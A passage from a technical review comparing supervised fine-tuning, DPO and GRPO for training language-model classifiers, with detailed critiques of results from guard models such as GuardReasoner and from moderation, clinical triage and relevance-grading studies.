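(The paper gives a mean of 74.71 for the first row, but its three scores average 72.28.)

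Hard-sample DPO raised the mean by 0.97, 0.67 and 0.70 points. Scores on response harm improved at every size, but the 1B model lost 1.39 points on prompt harm and the 3B model lost 0.23 on refusals. When the pairs came only from the model's own samples, the mean gains were 0.52, 0.21 and 0.25, so the additional models' samples accounted for about 0.45 points of each gain. For the 8B model, the DPO stage took 5.3 GPU-hours, compared with 25.2 for SFT.

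These gains are small compared with the variation in the paper's own scores. The finished 1B model scores 79.06 on response harm in the main results but 79.78 in the ablation. Still, the mean rose at all three model sizes, which is some evidence of a real effect.

The gains may not come from the DPO loss, though. Liu, Gao and colleagues set β to 0.01 and added the SFT loss with a weight of 2 to prevent collapse. If the SFT term covers the chosen outputs and sums over their tokens, as in the paper's formula, its gradient on their log-probability is 400 times the DPO term's at the start of training (2 against 0.005). If the code instead averages over roughly 260 tokens, the SFT gradient is still about 1.5 times as large. The ablation has no run that continues SFT on the chosen outputs without DPO, and none that weights all examples equally, so it also doesn't show whether giving harder examples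 more weight helped.

The label-only baseline looks too weak. Its 8B model scored below its 1B model, and an 8B model trained on one of the four datasets averaged 78.89. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) retrained the 1B Llama model on GuardReasoner's data, with three seeds per setting. One epoch of SFT gave a mean F1 of 81.42 with labels alone and 81.35 with rationales. A fine-tuning run without hard-sample DPO reached 81.93, while the released GuardReasoner-1B scored 82.05 in the same test. On this evidence, neither the rationales nor the DPO stage improved F1 much.

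Na also found that resampling the rationale changed the majority verdict on only about 5% of inputs. If a model's verdict rarely depends on which rationale it writes, sampling will produce few mixed examples.

Liu, Gao and colleagues also had annotators use GuardReasoner's predictions and explanations to relabel the test items it got wrong. With the corrected labels, the 8B model's F1 on prompt harm rose from 81.09 to 89.92, while the F1 of GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning rose from 78.00 to 81.28. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, but the original scores are the fairer comparison because the annotators checked only GuardReasoner's errors.

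### GuardReasoner against newer guard models

GuardReasoner is still competitive with 2026 models on accuracy, but it is slow. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several guards on the same three tasks. GuardReasoner-8B had a mean F1 of 83.95 and took 792 milliseconds per input. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, which outputs labels without a rationale, took 54 milliseconds and scored 84.52 or 82.91, depending on how the testers converted its labels. REALGUARD-8B scored 84.91 in 57 milliseconds. It starts from GuardReasoner's weights and replaces the written rationale with a few internal vectors, so GuardReasoner's training contributes to that result.

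Smaller label-only models have also matched larger models that write rationales. In Na's tests, an encoder with 395 million parameters, trained only on labels, scored 82.90, compared with 82.50 for GuardReasoner-3B. For models that also accept images, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports 77.31 on response harm for a 2B label-only guard and 76.56 for a 3B guard that writes rationales.

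GuardReasoner performs well across datasets. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) introduces LR-Guard, with a separate version for each training dataset. The version trained on ToxicChat scored 83.69 on that dataset's prompts, compared with 74.80 for GuardReasoner-8B. On WildGuard's prompts, it scored 73.80, compared with 89.02 for GuardReasoner-8B.

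### Should the hardest pairs get more weight or less?

GuardReasoner gives harder examples slightly more weight. Two studies of chat models found that difficult pairs can make DPO worse, but each of the three papers defines difficulty differently.

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measure how difficult each preference pair is for a model trained on other pairs. They split the data in half, train a model with DPO on each half, and compute its DPO loss on the other half. They do this for three random splits and average each pair's three losses. Pairs with a high average count as difficult. Their method, Selective DPO, discards the most difficult pairs and trains on the rest, from easy to difficult.

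In one experiment, Mistral-7B was trained on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers. A judge model preferred the resulting answers to GPT-4-Turbo's 28.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% after ordinary DPO. Corrected for answer length, the rates were 27.1% and 15.1%. On MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10, the gain was only from 7.3 to 7.4. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones.

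Gao and colleagues argue that these pairs exceed the model's capacity. On a smaller dataset, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3B model to 81% for a 14B model. To check whether bad labels were the cause instead, they reversed the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, which didn't help. That test is weak because reversing all of them helps only if more than half were mislabelled. In a more convincing test, reversing only the pairs that a separate reward model identified as mislabelled raised Mistral's win rate from 12.5% to just 13.1%.

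In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a pair difficult if its two answers have similar quality ratings. Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the easy pairs, starting with the largest rating gaps, and then runs SFT on the better answer from each difficult pair. On UltraFeedback, 7,387 pairs had a rating gap below 0.5 and were used for SFT.

With Llama-3-8B, MixDPO raised the length-corrected win rate from 9.4% under ordinary DPO to 14.4%, and the uncorrected rate from 16.8% to 36.7%. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the score fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. The results also depend heavily on the cutoff. When about half of the pairs went to SFT, the length-corrected win rate was 3.8% and the uncorrected rate was 2.6%, both well below ordinary DPO.

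Pang and colleagues also compared three ways to continue after the same DPO stage on easy pairs. SFT on the difficult pairs gave a better length-corrected win rate than discarding them or continuing with DPO. But they attribute part of the benefit to SFT countering DPO's tendency to produce long answers, which isn't a problem for a classifier that outputs one label.

The two chat studies report conflicting length-corrected results for Selective DPO. In Pang and colleagues' test with Llama-3-8B, it raised the uncorrected win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-corrected rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. Gao and colleagues, using a different judge model, found that the length-corrected rate rose from 18.2% to 24.9%. They acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer answers.

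The disagreement with GuardReasoner is less direct, because the three definitions can put the same post in different groups:

| Method | What makes a pair difficult | What happens to it | The community-centre post |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | Most sampled outputs are wrong | Up to 20% more weight, but no pair if all are wrong | Difficult |
| Selective DPO | The loss stays high after DPO on other pairs | Discarded | Depends on whether other pairs resemble it |
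| MixDPO | The two answers have similar ratings | SFT on the better answer | Easy, since one label is right and the other wrong |

GuardReasoner's rule excludes examples that the model never gets right, which may include many that Selective DPO would discard. The two methods still conflict on the remaining examples. Neither paper tests the other's rule on a classifier.

Selective DPO's measure also has a problem for classification. The DPO loss depends on how much the log-odds improve, so the filter could discard a post that stays at 99% on the correct label and keep one that rises from 1% to 17%, even though the model still misclassifies the second post.

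The filter could hurt rare classes most. An incitement pair has few similar pairs in the other half of the data, so its loss will tend to stay high even if the model could learn it from more examples. Discarding the half of all pairs with the highest loss could remove most of the incitement pairs. A team that tries this filter should rank pairs within each class, check the discarded pairs for wrong labels, and compare recall on rare classes after training with and without the discarded pairs.

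MixDPO's rule makes more sense for disputed posts. If annotators split 3–2 between two labels, both outputs have similar support, and DPO with a small β would make the model overconfident. SFT avoids this only if the team trains on all five votes rather than just the majority label.

### CarO

CarO (Wu, Lu and Mou, 2026) teaches a model to moderate ambiguous posts by comparing each one with similar cases, as a human moderator might use precedents. Wu, Lu and Mou trained Qwen2.5-7B on Chinese posts in six categories, including political content, bias and harmless posts. Each category had 1,200 training posts, so the results don't show how the method would handle a rare class.

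For each training post, they retrieved similar labelled posts and had DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, write a rationale that drew on them. If the rationale reached the wrong label, they asked R1 to revise it without revealing the correct label. They then ran SFT on the rationales and labels. At prediction time, the fine-tuned model writes its own comparison cases instead of retrieving them.

For the DPO stage, the fine-tuned model responded to each post twice, once with the retrieved cases in the prompt and once without them. The first output was used as the chosen response and the second as the rejected one. The pairs therefore train the model to compare posts with precedents, whether or not the comparison leads to the right label. For example, both outputs for the community-centre post could end in "no violation".

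| Training | F1 | Outputs that use an analogy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 0% |
| SFT on analogical rationales | 85.5 | 89.5% |
| The same, with revised rationales | 88.8 | 93.5% |
| The same, then DPO | 89.2 | 99.3% |

After DPO, almost every output included an analogy, but F1 rose by only 0.4 points, or about six posts in a test set of 1,500. These results fit the main aim of the DPO stage, which Wu and colleagues say is to make the reasoning more explicit and consistent. Revising the faulty rationales before SFT raised F1 by 3.3 points.

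The kind of rationale also mattered. Plain SFT on labels scored 84.2, SFT with ordinary step-by-step rationales scored 80.0, and a baseline modelled on GuardReasoner's two stages scored 81.6. On the bias category, where many posts are ambiguous, plain SFT scored 70.7, the GuardReasoner-style baseline 72.3 and CarO 81.2. Most of CarO's advantage probably comes from the analogies it learns during SFT. To make the DPO stage improve accuracy as well, a team could keep only the pairs in which the chosen label is right and the rejected label is wrong.

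## Measured differences between SFT and DPO on classification

In most published comparisons, researchers train a classifier with SFT, continue with DPO, and report its scores before and after DPO. A higher score after DPO doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, because the model has also trained for longer, sometimes on more labels, and may just output one label more often. These doubts also apply to GuardReasoner and CarO, whose DPO stages added less than one point of F1.

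### Clinical messages

The largest gain comes from *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (2025), in which Savage, Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on several tasks, including two kinds of classification. They ran SFT, chose the best model on a small development set, and ran DPO from that model on the same data. For classification, each preference pair consisted of the correct label and a wrong one.

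The simpler task uses an explicit rule that a passage describes a urinary tract infection if it mentions both pyuria (white blood cells in the urine) and urinary symptoms. GPT-4 wrote 800 passages, half of them with symptoms, and three physicians edited them. The training set had 300 passages and the test set 200. SFT raised Llama's F1 from 0.63 to 0.98, and DPO then lowered it to 0.95, which wasn't a significant change. Mistral rose from 0.73 to 0.97 with SFT and stayed there after DPO.

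The harder task is triage of real patient messages from Stanford's clinics. The model decides whether a message is urgent, and whether a physician or a medical assistant should answer it. The training set had 1,300 messages and the test set 200. On the choice between physician and assistant, SFT raised Llama's F1 only from 0.55 to 0.58, but DPO raised it to 0.74 (p < 0.001). On urgency, DPO raised Llama's F1 from 0.79 to 0.91, while Mistral's fell from 0.87 to 0.85.

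Mistral also improved on the choice between physician and assistant, reaching an F1 of 0.66 after DPO. The article gives its F1 after SFT as 0.52 in the abstract and 0.58 in the text, so the gain from SFT to DPO is either 14 points or 8. The 0.52 figure is more likely to be right, because Mistral's F1 before training was 0.49 and the reported p-value for the change under SFT is above 0.99, which fits a rise of 3 points better than a rise of 9.

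Training with SFT on 1,300 labelled messages did not significantly improve either model on either triage decision. This is odd because DPO learned from the same labels, so they must have contained something useful. SFT may have stopped too early or used poor settings. Savage and colleagues chose the number of training steps based on where the validation error levelled off, which is some evidence against stopping too early, but they report no SFT run as long as the DPO run. They also tried four learning rates and, for DPO, three values of β, so they may have tested three times as many configurations for DPO.

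A shift in the decision threshold could also explain part of the gain, since F1 for a single class can rise just because the model outputs that class more often. If 59% of the test messages needed a physician, a model that always output "physician" would have an F1 of 0.74 on that class, the same as Llama after DPO. The main text doesn't report class shares, precision or recall.

One physician, the first author, labeled every triage message, and the team left out the ambiguous ones. The models may therefore have learned that physician's habits, and the results don't cover messages on which clinicians would disagree. The study's 2024 preprint, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine*, lists classification with numeric data as a task, but the journal article doesn't report it.

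### Does SFT learn only word associations?

Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens "word-association" reasoning, which is enough for a simple rule, while DPO gives the model a deeper understanding because it also trains on wrong answers. They present this as a hypothesis and didn't measure it. A test would need passages whose words suggest the wrong label, such as one where a patient denies any burning or describes a sister's symptoms. If the hypothesis is right, the SFT model should misclassify such passages more often than the DPO model.

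Their scores fit both this explanation and simpler ones. F1 was already 0.98 on the urinary task, so DPO had almost no room to improve it. The two tasks also differ in who wrote the text, not only in difficulty. Patients wrote the triage messages, while GPT-4 wrote the urinary passages in response to two prompts, one asking for symptoms and one asking for none, so the two groups of passages may be unusually easy to tell apart.

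The proposed mechanism is also doubtful for a choice between two labels. The two probabilities have to sum to 1, so SFT already lowers the wrong label's probability whenever it raises the right one's, and naming the wrong label in a preference pair adds no information. The mechanism is more plausible for the study's open-ended exam questions, where the rejected answer was a wrong option from the original multiple-choice question and could teach the model about a specific mistake. On those questions, DPO raised accuracy from 28% to 36% for Llama and from 33% to 40% for Mistral.

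### More posts found, more false alarms

Gupta, Kumar and Sinha (2026), in *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, used DPO to make a classifier more likely to label posts as polarized. In this public competition, a post counts as polarized if it shows hostility between social or political groups. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA to write a short structured rationale followed by a 0 or 1. After SFT on 2,577 English posts, the model missed about half of the polarized posts in the development set.

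The preference pairs came from sampling several outputs per post and ranking them, with correct outputs first, then false positives, then false negatives. The order of the two errors can't affect any pair, because a polarized post can only produce false negatives and a harmless one only false positives. The model was pushed towards "polarized" because more pairs corrected false negatives than false positives.

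On the 160 development posts, recall rose from 0.51 to 0.78 with DPO, and precision fell from 0.83 to 0.71. The model found 46 of the 59 polarized posts instead of 30, but its false alarms rose from 6 to 19, for a net gain of three correct classifications. Macro-F1 still rose from 0.74 to 0.79 because the SFT model had underpredicted the rarer label.

The trade-off is clearer in the test results, which cover 1,452 posts. Gupta and colleagues produced these results after the competition, starting from a stronger SFT model trained on all 3,222 posts for ten epochs.

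| Training | Polarized posts missed | False alarms | Total errors | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 158 | 137 | 295 | 0.780 |
| SFT, then DPO on 330 pairs | 132 | 155 | 287 | 0.789 |
| SFT, then DPO on 721 pairs | 64 | 274 | 338 | 0.764 |

With 330 pairs, DPO found 26 more polarized posts but added 18 false alarms. Even if it changed no other verdicts, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.23. With 721 pairs, it found another 68 posts but added another 119 false alarms. Lowering the threshold typically produces this pattern, because each step down reaches posts that are less likely to be polarized. The SFT model might have reached similar results with a lower threshold and no DPO, but the team didn't test this and lists threshold tuning as future work.

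More SFT helped about as much as DPO did. Extending SFT from three epochs to ten raised macro-F1 on the test set from 0.771 to 0.780, and DPO on the 330 pairs added another 0.009. The team's competition entry, trained with SFT on 2,577 posts and then DPO, scored 0.766 and placed 54th of 62. That score was below both the organisers' baseline of 0.780 and SFT alone on the full training set.

*LREF* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite problem, a model that graded too generously after SFT. The model, built on Llama 2 7B for the shopping site JD.com, grades how well a product matches a search on a five-level scale: exact, significant, marginal, trivial or irrelevant. It mislabelled 9% of the training data, and in 70% of those errors it output "significant". When the model listed several candidate answers in order of probability, the correct grade came second in 80% of the cases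 it had overrated. Tang, Wang and colleagues therefore made preference pairs from these errors, with the correct grade as the chosen output and the model's own answer as the rejected one.

DPO raised accuracy on the five grades from 66.2% to 67.1%. On the yes-or-no question of whether a product is relevant, precision rose from 82.7% to 84.1% and recall fell from 86.1% to 85.8%. If "relevant" covers the top two grades, the model accepted about ten fewer poor matches per 1,000 search results and missed one or two more good ones. This is a much better trade-off than on polarization. The improvement could come from better separation of relevant from irrelevant products, or from correcting a threshold that was far too lenient.

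The test set is large enough that the result is unlikely to be due to chance, though the paper gives its size as 33,000 in the text and 330,000 in a table. The paper doesn't compare DPO with further SFT on the same errors, but an earlier stage of the project allows a rough comparison. When Tang and colleagues ran SFT on GPT-written explanations of the model's mistakes, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 66.2% and macro-F1 from 55.4 to 56.2. DPO raised accuracy by about the same amount but lowered macro-F1 to 55.9. Since F1 weighted by class size also rose, the more common grades must have gained while at least one less common grade lost.

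### Class balance

DPO pulls a model towards whichever label is preferred most often in the pairs, as the earlier base-rate calculation showed. *From Baselines to Preferences* (Arcan, 2026) tests class balancing most directly. The model classifies transcripts of clinical-style interviews using four labels that combine anxiety and depression. Arcan ran each method with LoRA and with QLoRA, a variant that compresses the frozen weights to save memory.

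With QLoRA, balancing the classes raised DPO's best macro-F1 from 0.217 to 0.349 and its average over four runs from 0.190 to 0.295. With LoRA, the best score hardly changed (0.247 to 0.249). Guessing labels at random in their true proportions would score about 0.25, so DPO without balancing did no better than guessing.

Balanced DPO only matched simpler methods. The best SFT run scored 0.340, and BERT, a small encoder from 2018, scored 0.352. A balanced run of ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model, had the top score of 0.380. With classes weighted by size, balanced DPO scored 0.537, well below SFT's 0.645 and BERT's 0.664.

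Arcan doesn't list the shares of the four classes, but they can be inferred from the results for another method, KTO. KTO's average recall was exactly 0.25, which is what a model gets by giving every passage the same label. Its precision and its scores on the separate anxiety and depression tasks imply that this label was "neither", and that about 59% of passages had both conditions, 32% had neither, 7% had only anxiety and 2% had only depression.

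With these shares, a model could reach SFT's scores with an F1 of about 0.7 on the two common classes and close to zero on the two rare ones. Balanced DPO's scores are consistent with an F1 of about 0.6 on the common classes and above zero on the rare ones. So balancing probably improved results on the rare classes and made them considerably worse on the common ones, but the two rare classes together contain only about 13 people.

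A more serious problem is that the same people may appear in both the training and test sets. The data table lists 97 people with anxiety labels and 89 with depression labels in each set. The percentages imply 142 people per set, but the corpus has only 189 interviews. This could be a copying error, but the average text is 1,034 units long in the training set and 349 in the test set, a ratio of almost three to one. That would fit a split that put three-quarters of each interview in the training set and the rest in the test set. The accuracies for the longest text window also fit a test of 173 passages, which is too many for the 47 remaining interviews but plausible for 142 short texts. If the sets do share people, a model could score well by recognising them.

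Loftus, Mülthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs and Preference Optimization for Agreement-Aware HateWiC Classification*, used DPO to predict how much annotators agree. Their dataset has about 3,800 example sentences from Wiktionary, and three annotators judged whether a given word in each was hateful. In one task, the model predicts the majority verdict, and in the other, it predicts whether all, most, few or none of the annotators found the word hateful. Each rejected output had the same wording as the chosen one, except for a wrong label or quantifier.

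The study started from two versions of Llama 3 8B. One had been through general SFT only, and the other, called Instruct, had also been trained on human preferences. Neither had been trained on this task, so the study compares DPO against having no task-specific training and can't show whether DPO is better than SFT. On the majority verdict, DPO raised the SFT version's macro-F1 from 0.760 to 0.762 and the Instruct version's from 0.640 to 0.689. SFT on the same 3,100 training sentences might have helped the Instruct version just as much.

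After DPO, macro-F1 on the agreement task fell from 0.271 to 0.240 for the SFT version and rose from 0.308 to 0.311 for the Instruct version. The published confusion matrices suggest that DPO helped so little because both models moved further towards "none", the most common label, which they were already overusing. "None" is correct for 33% of the sentences. The SFT version gave that answer 63% of the time before DPO and 74% after, and the Instruct version gave it 43% of the time before and 47% after.

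Even after DPO, the models missed almost all of the sentences that all three annotators found hateful. The Instruct version identified 20 of 971 before DPO and 38 after. The small gains also depended on the prompt. When Loftus and colleagues reworded the question in simpler language and tested it on one-tenth of the data, DPO lowered the macro-F1 of both versions.

*Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs* (Mahajan and Rangaswamy, 2025), the study closest to the community-centre example, found no benefit from DPO. It sorted 4,933 Indian social media posts into derogatory speech, exclusionary speech and dangerous speech (speech that could lead to physical harm). Mahajan and Rangaswamy ran SFT on Llama 3.1 8B with 3,156 posts, then DPO with 790 posts that the model hadn't seen. In each pair, they rejected the most probable wrong label, which is the most useful one to reject, as argued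 in the previous section.

On 987 test posts, macro-F1 fell from 69.5 to 68.4. F1 rose by 0.2 points on derogatory speech, the most common class in the pairs, and fell by 2.2 on exclusionary speech and 1.3 on dangerous speech. This is consistent with a shift towards the common label, but the changes are too small to confirm one. SFT versions of Llama with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters scored 68.6, 69.5 and 68.2, so a one-point difference between models means little here.

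The DPO model didn't improve, even with 790 additional labelled posts. However, Mahajan and Rangaswamy made a pair from every post, including the probably about 70% that the model already labelled correctly. They conclude that DPO suits style and preferences, not classification. One run on one model, with most pairs drawn from easy posts, is weak support for such a general claim.

### Training budget and computing cost

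None of these studies continues SFT for as much computing time as DPO used. The closest to a fair comparison of training budgets is *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026), which trained a much smaller model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. It used 283,011 training examples and 40,430 development examples, and each preference pair consisted of the correct and the incorrect label.

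| Training | Epochs before the best result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 9 | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 7 | 89.46% |
| SFT for 3 epochs, then DPO | 3 + 9 | 89.77% |
| SFT for 9 epochs, then DPO | 9 + 5 | 90.05% |

SFT alone scored 0.4 points higher than DPO alone when each ran for ten epochs. Nine epochs of SFT followed by DPO scored highest, but beat SFT alone by only 0.18 points, or 73 of the 40,430 question pairs. Chance could explain that difference if the two models disagreed on more than about 1,400 pairs. Feng and Yang ran each setting once and picked the best epoch using the same data on which they report results, so they don't claim that the differences are significant. In an earlier hyperparameter search, they also ran DPO from the same nine-epoch model with three values of β. The best run reached 89.75%, slightly below SFT alone.

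The "DPO only" loss in this experiment may be a rescaled form of the SFT loss. The paper's formula has no reference model, which standard DPO includes. With two labels, the formula reduces to −log σ(β*m*), where *m* is the log-odds of the correct label. This is the SFT loss with the log-odds multiplied by β, here 0.2. If the code matches the formula, it's no surprise that DPO and SFT scored about the same.

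Other choices affected accuracy far more. Increasing the training data from 2,830 to 28,300 examples raised accuracy from 78.7% to 83.9%, and using all 283,000 raised it to 88.7%. Accuracy after SFT was more than two points higher when training all the weights than when using LoRA. DPO helped more when SFT had used LoRA, raising accuracy from 87.7% to 88.5%, so it may partly make up for weaker SFT. That would also fit the clinical triage results.

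*MedLLM* (2026) reports a similar result for a medical question-answering model with about 100 million parameters. DPO sharply widened the gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers but changed accuracy only slightly. This result would be expected from Chen and colleagues' work on ranking accuracy, since DPO can lower its loss by widening gaps that already favour the right answer.

DPO also takes longer per training step. Savage and colleagues timed both methods on a single A100 GPU. On the urinary task, 1,000 steps took about 20 minutes with SFT and 50 with DPO. On a summarisation task, they took 50 minutes with SFT and 160 with DPO. DPO therefore took 2.5 to 3.2 times as long, and the time for 1,000 DPO steps on the urinary task would have been enough for another 2,500 steps of SFT.

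A rough count of operations gives a similar ratio. Running a text through the model takes one unit of computation, and calculating the gradient takes about two more, so SFT takes three units per example. DPO does the same for two outputs, which takes six units, and also runs both outputs through the reference model, which adds two. The total is eight units, about 2.7 times as much as SFT.

Most of this computation is unnecessary for a one-token label, because both outputs follow the same prompt and a single run gives the probabilities of both labels. The trained model then needs three units of compute and the reference model one, for a total of 1.3 times the compute of SFT. If the team stores the reference model's probabilities before training starts, each training step takes about as much compute as in SFT. Standard DPO software usually processes the two outputs separately, so combining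 them into one run may take some programming.

When the outputs include rationales, the two outputs in a pair contain different text, so DPO again needs the full amount of compute. Sampling outputs to build the pairs takes additional compute. But training only on mixed examples requires far fewer examples, and GuardReasoner's DPO stage took about a fifth as many GPU-hours as its SFT stage.

### The comparisons side by side

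The "without DPO" column gives the score after SFT on the task, except for hateful words, where the models had no training on the task.

| Task and model | Source | DPO data | Measure | Without DPO | With DPO | Smallest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection, Llama | Savage and colleagues | 300 passages | F1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | About 50% |
| Urinary infection, Mistral | Savage and colleagues | 300 passages | F1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | About 50% |
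| Physician or assistant, Llama | Savage and colleagues | 1,300 messages | F1 | 0.58 | 0.74 | Not given |
| Physician or assistant, Mistral | Savage and colleagues | 1,300 messages | F1 | 0.52 or 0.58 | 0.66 | Not given |
| Urgency, Llama | Savage and colleagues | 1,300 messages | F1 | 0.79 | 0.91 | Not given |
| Urgency, Mistral | Savage and colleagues | 1,300 messages | F1 | 0.87 | 0.85 | Not given |
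| Anxiety and depression, unnamed model | Arcan | 142 interviews, balanced | Macro-F1 | 0.340 | 0.349 | About 2% |
| Polarization, Qwen2.5-7B | Gupta and colleagues | 330 pairs | Macro-F1 | 0.780 | 0.789 | 37% |
| Shopping relevance, Llama 2 7B | Tang and colleagues | Not given | Macro-F1 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 1% |
| Hateful words, majority, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Loftus and colleagues | 3,100 sentences | Macro-F1 | 0.640 | 0.689 | 47% |
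| Hateful words, agreement, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Loftus and colleagues | 3,100 sentences | Macro-F1 | 0.308 | 0.311 | 20% |
| Extreme speech, Llama 3.1 8B | Mahajan and Rangaswamy | 790 posts | Macro-F1 | 0.695 | 0.684 | 28% |
| Same question or not, GPT-2 | Feng and Yang | 283,011 question pairs | Accuracy | 89.87% | 90.05% | Not given |

DPO produced large gains over an SFT model only on clinical triage, where SFT had achieved least. Both models improved at choosing between physician and assistant, but only Llama improved on urgency. Only the interview and shopping data are known to include a class as rare as incitement on the example platform. The apparent rare-class gain on the interviews depends on about 13 people, who may also have been in the training set. On the shopping data, macro-F1 fell slightly, and nobody has published the scores for the rarest grade immediately before and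 after DPO. A team with a 5% class therefore can't tell from these studies whether DPO would help, and would have to run the comparison on its own data.

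## Reinforcement learning on correct labels

SFT and DPO usually train a model on outputs that were fixed before training. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains it on outputs it generates during training, and for a classifier this requires only the correct labels as annotation. The RL-trained classifiers in this section were all trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for each post and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

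### One GRPO update

For the community-centre post, the model gives "no violation", "derogatory" and "incitement" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The training program samples a group of eight outputs. Suppose five end in "no violation", two in "derogatory" and one in "incitement". The "incitement" output is correct and earns a reward of 1, and the other seven earn 0.

The program then converts each reward into an advantage:

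advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

When one of the eight outputs is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct output has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong output has an advantage of −0.38. The eight advantages sum to zero.

Finally, the program changes the weights to raise or lower the log-probability of each output in proportion to its advantage. If the outputs are single labels, the average push on the logits is 0.33 for "incitement", −0.24 for "no violation" and −0.09 for "derogatory". Unlike a single DPO pair, the group pushes both wrong labels down. If one of them gained probability, it would appear more often in the next group and training would push it down harder.

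When an output includes a rationale, every token in the output gets the same advantage. If a sentence appears in both correct and incorrect outputs, the correct ones raise its probability and the incorrect ones lower it, and these effects roughly cancel over many groups. Words that appear mainly in correct outputs, such as a mention of the planned attack, become more probable. SFT trains on one reference rationale, so it doesn't make this distinction.

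GRPO also has two ways to limit how much training changes the model. Clipping removes the incentive to move an output's probability further once it has changed by a set fraction since the output was sampled. A KL penalty, like the one used to derive DPO, keeps the model close to a reference model. Liu and colleagues at Meta report better results with the penalty turned off.

### Groups that teach nothing

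If all eight outputs are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the post contributes nothing to the update. A model that labels a post correctly 2% of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%, of producing at least one correct output in a group of eight, and about 73% in a group of 64.

| Probability of the correct label | Groups of 8 with both right and wrong outputs | Groups of 64 |
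|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 10% | 57% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% |

*DRIFT* (2026) sets a practical range of success rates for groups of eight, about 0.18 to 0.82, outside which fewer than 80% of groups are informative. The community-centre post's success rate of 0.1 is below that range. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates that 44% of groups of eight would be uninformative on a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates.

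Training can draw more samples per post with larger groups or repeated passes through the data. For a post the model gets right 2% of the time, eight passes with groups of eight give the same 73% chance of at least one correct output as one group of 64, if the model doesn't change between passes. Either way, each correct output takes 50 samples on average.

Raising the success rate is often more efficient. If SFT first raises the model's success rate on the post from 2% to 10%, the share of groups of eight that are informative rises from 15% to 57%. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) instead gives the model the beginning of a reference solution and lets it finish. For the community-centre post, the program could supply "Earlier replies call for an attack on the group that meets there" and have the model write the rest. However, someone would have to write that sentence, and a hint that gives away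 the label would leave the model little to learn.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between the share of problems with no correct output and the model's relative performance. This doesn't prove that those problems hinder training, since a weaker model would fail on more problems anyway.

### The same post under SFT, DPO and RL

Suppose the model outputs one of two labels without a rationale, and let *p* be the probability of the correct one. The plain policy gradient, which increases the expected reward directly, pushes the log-odds by *p*(1 − *p*). This is the SFT push, 1 − *p*, multiplied by how often the model produces the correct label. Bay and Yearick prove that the size of GRPO's update for a group is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In very large groups, the average push is therefore √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

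The table shows the initial training signal for three posts. DPO starts from the reference model with β = 0.1. The row for groups of eight uses Bay and Yearick's exact formula, which includes groups that provide no training signal.

| Method | Correct label at 2% | At 50% | At 95% | Push at 2% divided by push at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 20 |
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
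| Plain policy gradient | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.4 |

Only the ratios within a row of the table are comparable, because teams use different learning rates for different methods and the Adam optimiser rescales the gradients. SFT weights the 2% post 20 times as heavily as an easy one, DPO weights them equally, and GRPO weights the easy one more. The sevenfold difference between SFT and GRPO on the 2% post doesn't mean that SFT changes the model's prediction for it seven times as fast.

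GRPO's push on the hard post grows as the model's probability of the correct label rises, from 0.14 at 2% to 0.50 at 50% in large groups. DPO's push shrinks over the same range, from 0.05 to 0.04 with β = 0.1 and from 0.50 to 0.02 with β = 1. So GRPO starts slowly on a hard post, but its push doesn't weaken just before the label changes.

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards helps the model learn from hard posts. Without the division, a post the model labels correctly 50% of the time gets 13 times the training signal of one it labels correctly 2% of the time. With it, the ratio falls to 3.6 in very large groups and about 9 in groups of eight. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, stalled on them.

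The division also gives more weight to correct answers reached by luck. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that each correct output has a weight of √(wrong/right), where "wrong" and "right" are the numbers of wrong and right outputs in its group. One correct output among 64 has a weight of 7.9, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. In mathematics, a wrong method seldom gives the right number, but a classifier with three labels can easily reach the correct label "incitement" for a bad reason, such as a slur elsewhere in the thread. GRPO would then strongly reinforce that reason.

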